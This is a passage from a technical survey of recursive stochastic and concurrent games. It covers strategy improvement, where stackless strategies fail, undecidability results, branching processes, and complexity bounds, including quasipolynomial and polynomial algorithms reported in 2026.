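because $\sigma$ uses one particular mixed action at $u$ and the matrix game allows the best one. All other equations hold. If the inequality is strict at some $u$, the maximiser switches to an optimal mixed action of $A_u(q^\sigma)$ at $u$ and changes nothing else. Call the new strategy $\sigma'$, and let

$$t_1=q^\sigma_u,\qquad t_2=\operatorname{val}A_u(q^\sigma),\qquad t_3=q^{\sigma'}_u.$$

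The claim is that $t_3\ge t_2>t_1$, and that no other vertex loses.

As in the turn-based case, the proof changes the game at $u$ so that play reaching $u$ exits with probability $t$ and otherwise enters a trap. For fixed stackless and memoryless strategies elsewhere, the probability of finishing is again a power series in $t$ with non-negative coefficients. Its graph can therefore cross the line $y=t$ only from above to below as $t$ increases. Without calls, the series would have no terms beyond the first power of $t$, because play could reach $u$ at most once before ending.

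In a concurrent game the maximiser's new action at $u$ may be a mixture. For each action $b$ of the minimiser at $u$, let $h_b(t)$ be the probability of finishing after the maximiser's mixture meets $b$, if the minimiser plays as well as possible afterwards in the cut game. For each fixed strategy of the minimiser, this is an average of power series, which is again a power series with non-negative coefficients. The minimiser needs to consider only finitely many strategies, and the smallest of finitely many functions that cross the line only downwards also crosses it only downwards. The proof now takes four steps:

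1. At $t=t_1$, the cut game gives every vertex its old guarantee. The new mixture is optimal in $A_u(q^\sigma)$, so $h_b(t_1)\ge t_2$ for every $b$.
2. Since $h_b$ never decreases, $h_b(t)\ge t_2>t$ for every $t$ from $t_1$ up to but not including $t_2$.
3. Since $h_b$ crosses the line only downwards, $h_b(t)>t$ for every $t$ below $t_1$ as well.
4. Against $\sigma'$ the minimiser has a best reply that is pure, stackless and memoryless. If it plays $b$ at $u$, then $t_3$ must satisfy $h_b(t_3)=t_3$, and there is no such number below $t_2$.

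As in the turn-based case, no other vertex does worse, because its probability of finishing in the cut game never decreases in $t$.

The house with extra rounds, where a near miss in the cellar means that the searcher must win two more games, shows the numbers at work. Let the searcher start with a fair coin. Against a hider who always picks the attic, the searcher succeeds with probability 1/2. Against one who always picks the cellar, the probability is the smaller solution of $x=\tfrac14(1+x^2)$, which is $2-\sqrt3$. So $t_1\approx0.268$. The matrix game now has 1 and 0.536 on the diagonal, which gives $t_2\approx0.349$, and the searcher should pick the attic with this same probability. In the cut game,

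$$h_{\text{attic}}(t)=0.349,\qquad h_{\text{cellar}}(t)=0.326\,(1+t^2).$$

The $t^2$ appears because the searcher has to win twice after a near miss. These functions meet the line $y=t$ at 0.349 and 0.370. The hider chooses the lower one, so $t_3\approx0.349$. The searcher's guarantee after a near miss also rises, from $0.268^2\approx0.072$ to $0.349^2\approx0.122$. The next improvement raises the guarantee to 0.359, and the value is about 0.361.

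### From improvements to determinacy

The order of the improvements matters. If a game contains two separate snowball games, the runner can keep improving the strategy in the first forever and never improve it in the second. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore always choose the improvable vertex that has gone longest without improvement.

With $n$ vertices, each one that can be improved gets its turn within $n$ steps, unless improvements elsewhere have already closed the gap. Let $\sigma_0,\sigma_1,\dots$ be the strategies in order, and let $P$ be the right-hand side of the equations. The guarantees then satisfy

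$$q^{\sigma_i}\;\le\;P(q^{\sigma_i})\;\le\;q^{\sigma_{i+n}}.$$

The guarantees never decrease and never exceed the value $q$, so they converge to some vector $q'\le q$. Both outer terms converge to $q'$, and since $P$ is continuous, $P(q')=q'$. The value is the least non-negative solution of the equations, so $q'\ge q$, and hence $q'=q$.

So for every $\varepsilon>0$, all the strategies from some point on are ε-optimal from every vertex when play starts with an empty stack. Because the minimiser has an optimal stackless and memoryless strategy, restricting both players to such strategies does not change the game's value. The result also covers finite reachability games, which are games without calls. For these, the sequence may start from any memoryless strategy, proper or not.

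The method is harder to carry out in a single-exit recursive game than in a finite game. Each step requires solving a recursive decision process for the minimiser, and the answer may be irrational, as $2-\sqrt3$ was after the first strategy in the house.

Recursion can also make a small risk more expensive. Take a procedure that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the players play a snowball game without ice, and the procedure returns if the runner gets home. On tails, it calls itself twice. If the runner runs with probability $p$ in every round, a thrower who always throws holds each snowball game to $1-p$, and the procedure returns with probability

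$$x=\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12x^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x=1-\sqrt p.$$

The value is 1, and the runner can get arbitrarily close to it by choosing $p$ small enough. But guaranteeing 0.99 requires $p=1/10{,}000$ here, compared with $1/100$ in a single snowball game.

For the same reason, no single stackless strategy is close to optimal for all stacks. If $m$ snowball games are pending, the value is still 1, because a runner who looks at the stack can take less risk in each game when more are pending. Against a thrower who always throws, a runner with a fixed $p$ wins all $m$ games with probability $(1-p)^m$, which tends to 0 as $m$ grows.

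## Multiple exits and other payoffs: where stackless strategies stop sufficing

In a single-exit termination game, the stack multiplies every payoff at the current vertex by the same number, so it does not change which action is best. The stack can change the best action if a call can return in more than one way, or if the players care about something other than termination.

### One procedure, two callers

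Take a main component with two boxes, $b_1$ followed by $b_2$, that both call a component $C$. In $C$ the maximiser picks one of two exits, $e_1$ or $e_2$. After the first call, play goes on to $b_2$ only if $C$ returned through $e_1$. After the second call, play terminates only if $C$ returned through $e_2$. Any other return leads to a trap.

A maximiser who looks at the stack picks $e_1$ under $b_1$ and $e_2$ under $b_2$, and wins with probability 1. A stackless and memoryless maximiser picks $e_1$ with the same probability $q$ under both, so wins with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4. A pure stackless and memoryless strategy always loses.

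The minimiser can need the stack too. Suppose we swap the trap with the main exit and let the minimiser choose in $C$. A minimiser who sees the stack can prevent termination for certain, but if the minimiser can't see it, play terminates with probability $1-q(1-q)$, which is at least 3/4.

To see what has changed, suppose a component has exits $e_1,\dots,e_m$, and let $F_i$ be the chance of finishing the game once the current call has returned through $e_i$. If a plan for the rest of the call leaves through $e_i$ with probability $p_i$, its overall chance of success is

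$$p_1F_1+\dots+p_mF_m.$$

With one exit this is $pF$, so the plan with the largest $p$ is best whatever $F$ is. With two exits, the best plan depends on how $F_1$ compares with $F_2$, and both values depend on the stack. In the example, $(F_1,F_2)$ is $(1,0)$ under $b_1$ and $(0,1)$ under $b_2$.

The example also shows that the sum over exits is correct when chance makes all the decisions but fails once a player chooses. The maximiser can make $C$ return with probability 1 through whichever exit it picks, so if both return ports led straight to the end, the sum would be 2. Gorlin and Ramakrishnan (2018) meet the same obstacle in *XPL*, a logic for systems that combine chance with choice. Their algorithm handles formulas whose parts a player can optimise separately. Termination with one exit gives such a formula, but their formula for two exits mixes the possible returns of a call, so the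 algorithm does not cover it.

### A value but no optimal strategy

By the theorem of Martin, Maitra and Sudderth, every multi-exit termination game has a value, but an optimal strategy may not exist, even with one player. In an example by Etessami and Yannakakis, a procedure has two exits, and the player wants the outermost call to leave through exit 1. At the entry, the player can either call the procedure again or leave through exit 2. If an inner call returns through exit 1, the outer call also leaves through exit 1. If it returns through exit 2, the outer call leaves through each exit with probability 1/2.

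A player who makes $n$ nested calls and then leaves gets $n$ coin tosses on the way back, and wins with probability $1-2^{-n}$. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy wins with probability 1, because a player who never stops calling never returns.

Both pure stackless strategies win with probability 0, because one calls forever and the other leaves through exit 2 at once. A player who randomises, calling again with probability $\lambda$ every time regardless of the stack, wins with probability $\lambda/(2-\lambda)$, which is about 0.98 for $\lambda=0.99$. In the game with two callers, however, no stackless and memoryless strategy comes close to the value.

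### Why no algorithm can solve these games

Etessami and Yannakakis show that this coin-tossing procedure is a small case of a much harder problem. A probabilistic finite automaton reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in a chosen state. Paz proved in 1971 that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above the threshold.

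Etessami and Yannakakis turn an automaton into a game for one player, the maximiser:

1. Build a component with one exit for each state of the automaton.
2. At the entry, let the player either choose a letter, which calls the component again through a box for that letter, or leave through the exit for the automaton's initial state.
3. When a call through the box for letter $a$ returns through exit $i$, leave through exit $j$ with the probability that the automaton moves from state $i$ to state $j$ on reading $a$.

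The player pushes a word onto the stack in reverse. To test the word "ab", the player calls through the box for b, then through the box for a, and then leaves. As the calls return, random transitions simulate the automaton on a and then on b. The probability that the outermost call leaves through the accepting exit equals the probability that the automaton accepts the word.

The player makes every choice before the automaton starts, so it cannot react to the automaton's moves. Randomising only averages the acceptance probabilities of different words. The value of the game is therefore the supremum of these probabilities, and no algorithm can compare it with a given threshold. Blondel and Canterini showed in 2003 that Paz's problem remains undecidable for automata with two letters and 46 states, so the problem for games is already undecidable with 46 exits.

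No algorithm can approximate the value either. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can distinguish automata that accept some word with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ from those that accept every word with probability below $\varepsilon$. The proof uses words that record the steps of a machine with two counters. An automaton can check such a record with a small probability of error, and a word must repeat the record many times to be accepted with high probability. Such a word exists only if the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

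The remaining case is termination with probability exactly 1. The earlier procedure, which returns at once with probability $p$ and otherwise calls itself twice, returns with probability 1 if $p\ge\tfrac12$, and with probability $p/(1-p)$ otherwise. Etessami and Yannakakis replace its coin toss with a call to the automaton component. If the component leaves through the accepting exit, the procedure returns, and if it leaves through any other exit, the procedure calls itself twice.

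If some word has an acceptance probability of at least 0.99, the player can terminate with probability 1. If every word has an acceptance probability of at most 0.01, the player can terminate with probability at most $0.01/0.99$, or about 0.0101. So no algorithm can decide whether a lone player can force termination with probability 1, even when the value is known to be either 1 or near 0. The doubling matters because an algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability exactly 1.

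A lone minimiser could defeat the construction by calling forever. Etessami and Yannakakis prevent this by ending play with probability 1/2 at every call. Comparing the value with a threshold is still undecidable, as is deciding whether the value is 1. But long words now affect the result very little, so the proof does not rule out an algorithm that approximates the minimiser's value.

These results also imply that there is no computable bound on how much of the stack a maximiser must read to play nearly optimally. Once a lone player fixes a pure stackless strategy, only chance is left, and an algorithm can compare the termination probability with a threshold. If such strategies always came close to the value, an algorithm could approximate the value by trying them all, which the results above rule out. The same argument applies to strategies that read only the top $k$ boxes of the stack,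 for any computable $k$, because copies of the components can store those boxes.

Restricting the number of boxes instead of exits helps. If a game has only one box, the stack amounts to a counter, and researchers later found algorithms that decide whether the value is 1 and that approximate it in some cases.

### One exit and other payoffs

With a complicated enough payoff, a single-exit game can simulate a multi-exit one. The construction starts from a one-player multi-exit game and merges the exits of each component into one. After every return, the player announces which of the original exits the call used, and play continues from the matching return port. The payoff is 1 only if play terminates through the right original exit and every announcement is true, which a finite automaton can check by reading the play. Etessami and Yannakakis use this construction to prove that no algorithm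 can decide whether the player in a one-player, single-exit game can satisfy such a condition with probability 1, even when the condition is fixed.

Simpler payoffs can also make the stack matter. Suppose a plan for the rest of a call collects $r$ on average during the call and returns with probability $p$, and what follows the return is worth $F$. The plan is then worth $r+pF$, where only $F$ depends on the stack.

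| Payoff in a single-exit game | Worth of a plan | Can the best plan depend on $F$? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | $pF$ | No |
| Total of strictly positive rewards | $r+F$ if the call is certain to return, otherwise infinite | No |
| Total of rewards, some of them 0 | $r+pF$ | Yes |
| Probability of reaching a given vertex | $r+pF$, where $r$ is the chance of reaching it during the call and $p$ the chance of returning without having reached it | Yes |

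### Total rewards

With strictly positive rewards, a call that may never return has an infinite expected total, so the minimiser avoids such calls if possible and the maximiser prefers them. If the call is certain to return, the stack adds the same amount $F$ to the expected total for every strategy within the call. This is why both players can ignore the stack in turn-based games of this kind. Etessami and colleagues write the value of a call port as the value of the call plus the value of the return port, plus any reward for making the call.

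For example, let a procedure collect 2 and return with probability 2/3, and otherwise collect 3 and call itself twice. Its expected total satisfies

$$x=\tfrac23\cdot2+\tfrac13(3+2x),$$

so $x=7$. With the two probabilities exchanged, the procedure may never return, and the expected total is infinite.

If players choose simultaneously, they may have to randomise, and an optimal strategy may need infinite memory. Etessami and colleagues report that both players still have stackless, memoryless ε-optimal strategies.

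If rewards can be 0, a play that never returns can have a finite total. Suppose that in some component the minimiser can either return with reward 1, or take reward 2 and toss a fair coin that decides between returning and looping forever with reward 0. If the expected total reward after the return is $F$, the two options have expected totals $1+F$ and $2+F/2$. The second is smaller exactly when $F > 2$.

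Now suppose the caller has either 0 or 10 left to pay, with equal probability. A minimiser who sees the stack pays 1 or 7, an average of 4. The best stackless strategy always gambles and pays 4.5 on average. A maximiser who collects these amounts instead can average 6.5 by using the stack, but only 6 with a stackless strategy. Stackless strategies are therefore not enough for either player.

Sometimes no pure strategy attains the supremum. Etessami and colleagues describe a maximiser who can either return or call the same procedure again and collect 7 after that call returns. Making $n$ nested calls collects $7n$ in total, so the supremum is infinite. Every pure strategy collects a finite amount, and the pure stackless ones collect 0. A stackless player who calls again with probability $\lambda < 1$ collects $7\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ on average, which is finite but grows without bound as $\lambda$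 approaches 1.

A player who both randomises and looks at the stack does better still. Suppose this player returns with probability $1/(n+2)$ when $n$ calls are pending. The probability of making at least $n$ calls is then $1/(n+1)$. The sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is infinite, so the expected total is infinite, even though the player eventually returns with probability 1.

Etessami and colleagues combine the automaton component with the doubling procedure to prove that, in games with several exits, no algorithm can decide whether a lone minimiser can keep the expected total reward finite, even when all rewards are positive. This expectation is finite only if the player can make the procedure return at once with probability strictly above 1/2, because at exactly 1/2 the expected number of calls is infinite. They conjecture that the corresponding question for a maximiser is also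 undecidable.

### Reaching a vertex

Now suppose the maximiser's goal is to reach a vertex $v$ with any stack. In a single-exit component, the maximiser can either return or toss a fair coin that leads to $v$ or to a trap. Chance calls the component through one of two boxes with equal probability. After one box returns, play reaches $v$ with probability 0.9, and after the other it never does.

A maximiser who sees the stack returns under the first box and gambles under the second, and succeeds with probability $\tfrac12(0.9+0.5)=0.7$. A stackless maximiser succeeds with probability 0.5 by always gambling, 0.45 by always returning, and something in between by randomising. A minimiser with the same options can reduce the success probability to 0.25 with the stack, but only to 0.45 without it. So neither player is guaranteed a stackless strategy that is close to optimal.

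Etessami and Yannakakis also adapt their coin-tossing procedure to this payoff. The player either calls the procedure again or returns, and after each inner call returns, a fair coin toss sends play to $v$ or to the exit. As before, making $n$ nested calls succeeds with probability $1-2^{-n}$, and no strategy succeeds with probability 1.

The difference between having a value of 1 and having a strategy that achieves it matters for algorithms. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues showed in 2006 that an algorithm can decide whether a lone player in a single-exit game has a strategy that reaches $v$ with probability 1. In 2019, Etessami and colleagues still listed as open whether any algorithm can decide if the supremum of that probability over all strategies is 1.

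### Populations instead of programs

A program runs its calls one after another, while a population reproduces all at once. This difference matters for reaching a target type but not for termination.

The coin-tossing procedure shows the difference. In the population version, an individual of type X can die or have two children, one of type X and one of type Y. A Y becomes the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise dies. If every X has children, each generation produces a new Y, so the target appears with probability 1. In the recursive program, a strategy that always makes the call never reaches a coin toss, because the tosses happen only after a call returns.

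A static strategy, which treats all individuals of a type alike, is the counterpart of a stackless strategy. The player who wants to avoid the target always has an optimal static strategy, which is pure if the players do not choose simultaneously. The proof resembles the one for safety games.

Let $g_s$ be the value, for the avoiding player, of starting with one individual of type $s$, with $g=0$ for the target. The value of a population is the product of its members' values, since every line of descent has to avoid the target. Iterating the equations from 1 gives the values of avoiding the target for a limited number of generations, and these decrease to $g$ as that number grows.

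At each individual, the avoiding player chooses an action that is optimal when the children have the values $g$. Whatever the opponent does, the expected product in the next generation is then at least the current product. The product is 0 if the target has appeared and at most 1 otherwise, so after any number of generations, the probability that the target has not appeared is at least the initial product.

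The player who wants to reach the target may have no optimal static strategy. Suppose an individual can either split into two copies of itself or gamble, in which case it becomes the target or dies with equal probability. If all individuals split, the target never appears, and if all gamble, the first one succeeds with probability 1/2. But the player can win with probability 1 by letting one of each pair gamble while the other splits again, which allows infinitely many attempts.

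Randomising again brings the player close to certain success. If each individual gambles with probability 0.01, the player fails with probability about 0.005. No static strategy wins with probability 1, because the first individual may gamble and die. Etessami and colleagues note that in one-player branching processes, some strategy achieves the supremum whenever it is 1, which is not always the case in recursive programs.

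Zero rewards are also no longer a problem when reproduction is simultaneous. Etessami and colleagues state that both players then have optimal static strategies for total rewards, even if some rewards are 0. In their example with rewards of 7, a maximiser who always chooses to reproduce collects 7 in every generation after the first, for an infinite total.

### Learning without the stack

Hahn and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. Their method, Recursive Q-learning, estimates the value of each choice and updates the estimates as rewards arrive. They prove that it converges for single-exit models, and for multi-exit models without chance, under mild conditions.

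They assume that the program terminates in a finite expected number of steps under every strategy. Every call then returns with probability 1, so a plan in a single-exit component is worth $r+F$ even if some rewards are 0 or negative, and the learner can ignore the stack.

Discounting also ensures that totals are finite, but it makes the stack matter again. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose a player can collect 1 and return after one step, or collect 2 and return after ten. If $F$ is the value of what follows the return, the options are worth $1+0.9F$ and about $2+0.35F$. The slow option is better when $F=0$, and the fast one is better when $F=5$. The optimal choice can therefore depend on the stack even with a single exit, although the discounted payoff is the easiest one in finite games.

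When a component has several exits, Hahn and colleagues replace the stack with the list $F_1,\dots,F_m$ from before, which gives the expected reward still to come after leaving the current component through each exit. The best play is the same for any two stacks with the same list, so a neural network can take this fixed-length list as input instead of a stack of any height. The learner has to estimate the list. Hahn and colleagues also prove that comparing the best expected reward with a threshold is still undecidable. A learner can approximate the best reward to any accuracy if the expected stack height falls steadily under every strategy, at a known rate, and some further bounds hold.

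One of their proposed uses is a robot that has to reach a place without draining its battery. Charging by one unit is a call and using one unit is a return, so the height of the stack is the battery level. A stackless strategy for this robot would ignore how much charge is left.

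## Complexity results and experiments: the cost of finding memoryless strategies

No algorithm can approximate the value of every recursive game with several exits. Algorithms exist where memoryless or stackless strategies suffice, but their running times differ greatly. For finite turn-based games, the best bound on running time fell from exponential to polynomial, with most of the improvement coming within two months of 2026. Concurrent games remain harder, for reasons that the house and the snowball game illustrate.

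### Turn-based games: a short proof for either answer

Take a turn-based game with rational data, and ask whether the value of a state is at least some rational number α. If it is, the maximiser has an optimal pure memoryless strategy, which is just a list with one action per state. Anyone who doubts the answer can fix that list and compute what the minimiser can do against it. In a discounted game this means solving a linear program: maximise the sum of the numbers $v(s)$ subject to

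$$v(s)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,r(s,b)+\lambda\sum_{s'}\delta(s,b)(s')\,v(s')\qquad\text{for every state }s\text{ and action }b.$$

Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows at most like a fixed power of the input length. Similar linear programs exist for the other payoffs.

A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, and to coNP if every "no" answer has one. Here the minimiser's optimal memoryless strategy proves a "no", so the question belongs to both classes, as Anne Condon observed for reachability games in 1992. Belonging to both is strong evidence that the problem is not one of the hardest in NP, because otherwise NP and coNP would be equal, which few people believe.

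The argument does not give a fast algorithm, because one still has to find the list of actions, and with two actions in each of $n$ states there are $2^n$ lists. A single linear program does not solve the problem either. With two players, $v(s)$ must be at least as large as each option in the maximiser's states and at most as large as each option in the minimiser's states. Many vectors satisfy all these inequalities, and no obvious linear objective picks out the value.

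Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, showed that turn-based reachability games and turn-based mean-payoff games with chance are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. Without chance, parity games are a special case of mean-payoff games. In a parity game with $n$ states and priorities from 0 to $d$, each state of priority $i$ is given the reward $(-1)^i n^{d-i}$, which can be large but has few digits. When both players use pure memoryless strategies, play ends up repeating a cycle of at most $n$ states. If $i$ is the smallest priority on the cycle, a single state of that priority outweighs all the states with rewards of the opposite sign, because there are at most $n-1$ of those and each has a reward of size at most $n^{d-i-1}$. So the average reward is positive exactly when $i$ is even.

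### Freezing a random move

In 1995, Walter Ludwig found the first method that is clearly faster than trying every strategy. When each of the maximiser's $n$ vertices offers two moves, the algorithm starts from any pure memoryless strategy σ. It picks one of these vertices at random, fixes σ's move there, and solves the smaller game in the same way. If changing the fixed move would not improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm changes the move and repeats the process from the improved strategy.

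The change settles more than one vertex. For each vertex $i$, consider the best strategy that keeps σ's move at $i$, and rank the vertices by how good these strategies are. The new strategy beats the one belonging to the chosen vertex, so it also beats those of all lower-ranked vertices. No later strategy can therefore use σ's move at any of them. The algorithm never learns the ranking, but a random vertex is equally likely to have any rank, so on average a change settles about half of the vertices. If $f(n)$ is the expected number of one-player problems to solve, then $f(0)=1$ and

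$$f(n)\;\le\;f(n-1)+\frac{f(0)+f(1)+\dots+f(n-1)}{n},$$

which grows roughly like $e^{2\sqrt n}$. For $n=100$ the recurrence gives about 28 million, against $10^{30}$ strategies. The fastest variant, from July 2026, discards random actions instead of freezing random moves, and it also handles vertices with more than two moves.

Strategy improvement without such random choices can take exponentially many rounds, as Oliver Friedmann showed in 2009. A fixed discount factor removes the difficulty. Yinyu Ye had shown that policy iteration for one player needs at most on the order of

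$$\frac{mn}{1-\lambda}\log\frac{n}{1-\lambda}$$

rounds for $n$ states and $m$ actions, however long the numbers in the input are. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, improved this bound and extended it to two players, and Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since removed a logarithmic factor. None of this is much help with the mean payoff. The discount factor then has to be close enough to 1 for the discounted strategies to be optimal, and it may have to be exponentially close, even with a single player and a single chance vertex.

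### Quasipolynomial time

Parity games without chance were the first of these games found to have a quasipolynomial algorithm, meaning one that takes time $2^{(\log L)^c}$ for inputs of length $L$ and some constant $c$. This can grow faster than any polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* describes such an algorithm, which works because the winner can play without memory.

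If the odd player follows a memoryless winning strategy, every loop that can occur in play has an odd smallest priority, since otherwise the opponent could repeat it forever. Suppose a referee looks for a sequence of positions in the play such that the smallest priority between each position and the next is even. A sequence of more than $n$ positions visits some state twice, which gives a loop whose smallest priority is even, so the referee never finds one while the odd player follows such a strategy. The referee doesn't need to store the sequence, only one priority for each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about $n$, which is roughly $\log n$ numbers. Adding these numbers to the state turns the parity game into a reachability game with quasipolynomially many states.

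The trick does not work for mean payoffs, because the size of a loop's total matters, not just its sign. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues reported in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth* that every deterministic algorithm then known for turn-based reachability games took exponential time in the worst case.

That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, rated the release above the previous three decades of theoretical computer science combined. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the part that concerns his field, lists a family of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The algorithm for turn-based mean-payoff games with chance is deterministic and takes

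$$2^{O((\log(L+2))^2)}$$

bit operations, where $L$ is the length of the whole input, with rewards written in binary. It finds the states whose value is at least 0. To compare values with another number α, one subtracts α from every reward first. Since reachability games are mean-payoff games with an absorbing target, the bound covers them too.

### Polynomial time

In November OpenAI followed with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Khachiyan's ellipsoid method already solved linear programs in time polynomial in the number of bits of the input, but its number of arithmetic steps can grow when the numbers in the program get longer. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

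The consequence is immediate for one player against chance, because these games are linear programs, but two players take more work. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, borrow a construction from the November proof and begin with discounted games without chance. Their algorithm keeps a pure memoryless strategy for each player. The maximiser's strategy guarantees a payoff of at least $L$ and the minimiser's holds it to at most $U$, so the value lies between $L$ and $U$. Let $W$ be the largest gap between $L$ and $U$ in any state. The algorithm takes the midpoint of $L$ and $U$ in each state, solves an auxiliary fixed-point problem that can shift each midpoint by at most $W/4$ either way, and reads new moves for both players from the solution. Each player changes a move only where this improves the old guarantee, and the largest gap shrinks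 to $W/2$ or less.

This updates both players' strategies at once, which caused Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method to cycle. Cycling is impossible here because the two guarantees always bracket the value and the gap between them halves each round. With halving alone, the number of rounds would still grow with the size of the rewards. But every gap is a difference between the payoffs of strategies, and Lu and colleagues show that such differences can lie only in polynomially many clusters, each narrow enough to cross in polynomially many halvings. The gap moves from one cluster to the next in a single round, however far apart they are.

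Chance vertices then go one at a time. Replace a chance vertex $c$ by a terminal with an unknown worth $x$, and solve the game that remains. Let $g(x)$ be the expected worth of the successors of $c$ in this game, minus $x$. The function $g$ is strictly decreasing, and the true worth of $c$ is its only zero. For example, in a reachability game let $c$ lead to the target with probability 1/2, to a trap with probability 1/4, and otherwise to a vertex where the maximiser chooses between a gamble worth 0.4 and going back to $c$. Then

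$$g(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\max(0.4,\,x)-x.$$

The maximiser's best move in the smaller game depends on whether $x$ is more than 0.4. Since $g(0.4)=0.2$ is positive, the zero of $g$ lies above 0.4, so the maximiser goes back, and $x=\tfrac12+\tfrac14x$ gives $x=2/3$. The general algorithm likewise runs the solver for the smaller game with $x$ as a symbol. Whenever the solver has to compare $x$ with a number, the algorithm solves the smaller game again with that number in place of $x$ and checks the sign of $g$ there.

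Each chance vertex therefore roughly squares the running time, and the algorithm takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations on a game of size $N$ with $k$ chance vertices. It finishes by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1 that the optimal strategies stay optimal for every larger discount factor below 1, and are therefore optimal for the mean payoff.

This algorithm is strongly polynomial for a fixed number of chance vertices. With no chance vertices, it solves deterministic mean-payoff games and, by the reduction above, parity games. With many, the exponent $2^k$ makes it impractical. In a post of 28 November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) reports the remaining step, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in turn-based (perfect-information) zero-sum stochastic games with any number of chance vertices.

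### Concurrent games: square roots

In a concurrent game even the value can be awkward to write down. The house game has value $\sqrt2-1$, and a small change produces any other square root. Let a meeting in the cellar lead to a find with probability $1/a$ instead of 1/2, for a whole number $a\ge2$, and otherwise to another round. The matrix game then has 1 and $\frac1a+(1-\frac1a)v$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula for such matrices gives

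$$(a-1)\,v^2+2v-1=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{\sqrt a-1}{a-1}=-\frac{1}{a-1}+\frac{1}{a-1}\sqrt a.$$

The value thus has the form $d+e\sqrt a$ with rational $d$ and $e$. This is enough to encode the square-root-sum problem, which asks, for whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $k$, whether $\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}\ge k$. Build one house for each $a_i$, and let $C$ be the sum of the numbers $a_i-1$. At the start, chance sends the players to house $i$ with probability $(a_i-1)/C$. The factors $a_i-1$ cancel, and the value of the whole game is

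$$\frac{\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}-n}{C}.$$

So the sum is at least $k$ exactly when the value is at least $(k-n)/C$. For 2 and 3 the value is about 0.382, which is greater than 1/3, so $\sqrt2+\sqrt3\ge3$.

The square-root-sum problem, which involves comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, can be solved on a pocket calculator for small inputs. But a sum of many roots could lie extremely close to a whole number, and nobody knows how many digits are needed to tell them apart. Whether the problem is in NP is a long-standing open question. Etessami and Yannakakis reduced it to concurrent games in 2008.

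Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened this result in November 2026 by reducing the problem PosSLP to reachability games. PosSLP asks whether the number computed by a straight-line program is positive, and it is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. A straight-line program starts from 0 and 1 and adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results, one operation per line. Repeated squaring doubles the number of digits each time, so a few dozen lines can produce a number with billions of digits. The reduction turns any such program into a game whose value is at least 1/2 exactly when the program's result is on the right side of 0. Each state represents the number equal to twice its value minus 1. This number lies between −1 and 1, so each line of the program gets two states, and the line's result is the ratio of the numbers they represent. One gadget changes a sign, another averages two numbers,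 and a new one, in which both players randomise, multiplies two numbers up to a factor of 1/8. The resulting games have no random transitions, each player has only two actions, and every play ends in one of two absorbing states.

### Comparing a value with a threshold

There is an upper bound too, and it comes straight from the minimiser's memoryless strategy. The value of a concurrent reachability game at a state $s_0$ is below α exactly when there are mixed actions $y_s$ and numbers $w_s\ge0$ with $w_s=1$ at the targets, $w_{s_0}<\alpha$, and

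$$\sum_b y_s(b)\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b)(s')\,w_{s'}\;\le\;w_s$$

for every other state $s$ and every action $a$ of the maximiser. If such numbers exist, the induction for the minimiser shows that $w_s$ bounds the probability of reaching the target. Conversely, if the value is below α, the least fixed point and the minimiser's optimal actions satisfy all the inequalities.

This is a statement of the form "there exist real numbers such that certain polynomial inequalities hold". Such statements make up the existential theory of the reals. John Canny showed in 1988 that a computer can decide them with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. The class of problems that can be decided with polynomial memory is called PSPACE.

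Reversing the inequalities does not work for the maximiser, because a strategy that stalls can satisfy them. In the snowball game, a runner who always hides satisfies them all with the number 1. So for a long time existential proofs were known only for "no" answers, and for the mean payoff the best known method needed formulas that alternate "there exist" with "for all".

Asadi and Chatterjee get round the obstacle by discounting. The value is a root of a polynomial whose degree and coefficients have known bounds, so it either equals $\alpha$ or differs from $\alpha$ by at least some computable $\eta$. They choose a discount factor close enough to 1 that the discounted value is within $\eta/4$ of the true one, and ask whether the discounted value is above $\alpha-\eta/2$. In a discounted game both players have optimal memoryless strategies and neither gains by stalling, so a strategy together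 with a vector of bounds proves either answer. Since $\eta$ may have exponentially many digits, the formula defines such small numbers by repeated squaring, with $t_1=\tfrac12$ and $t_{i+1}=t_i^2$, which gives $2^{-2^i}$ after $i$ squarings.

Yes and no answers to the threshold problem for concurrent games now both have existential proofs, for reachability and for mean payoff. This includes the Big Match, although no memoryless strategy guarantees its maximiser a positive payoff. Another entry in the *OpenAI Math Collection* shows that real sentences of the form "there exist ... such that for all ..." can be decided in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE. Purely existential sentences are a special case, so the threshold problem is in the counting hierarchy too. PosSLP was already known to be in it.

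### Probabilities with a quadrillion zeros

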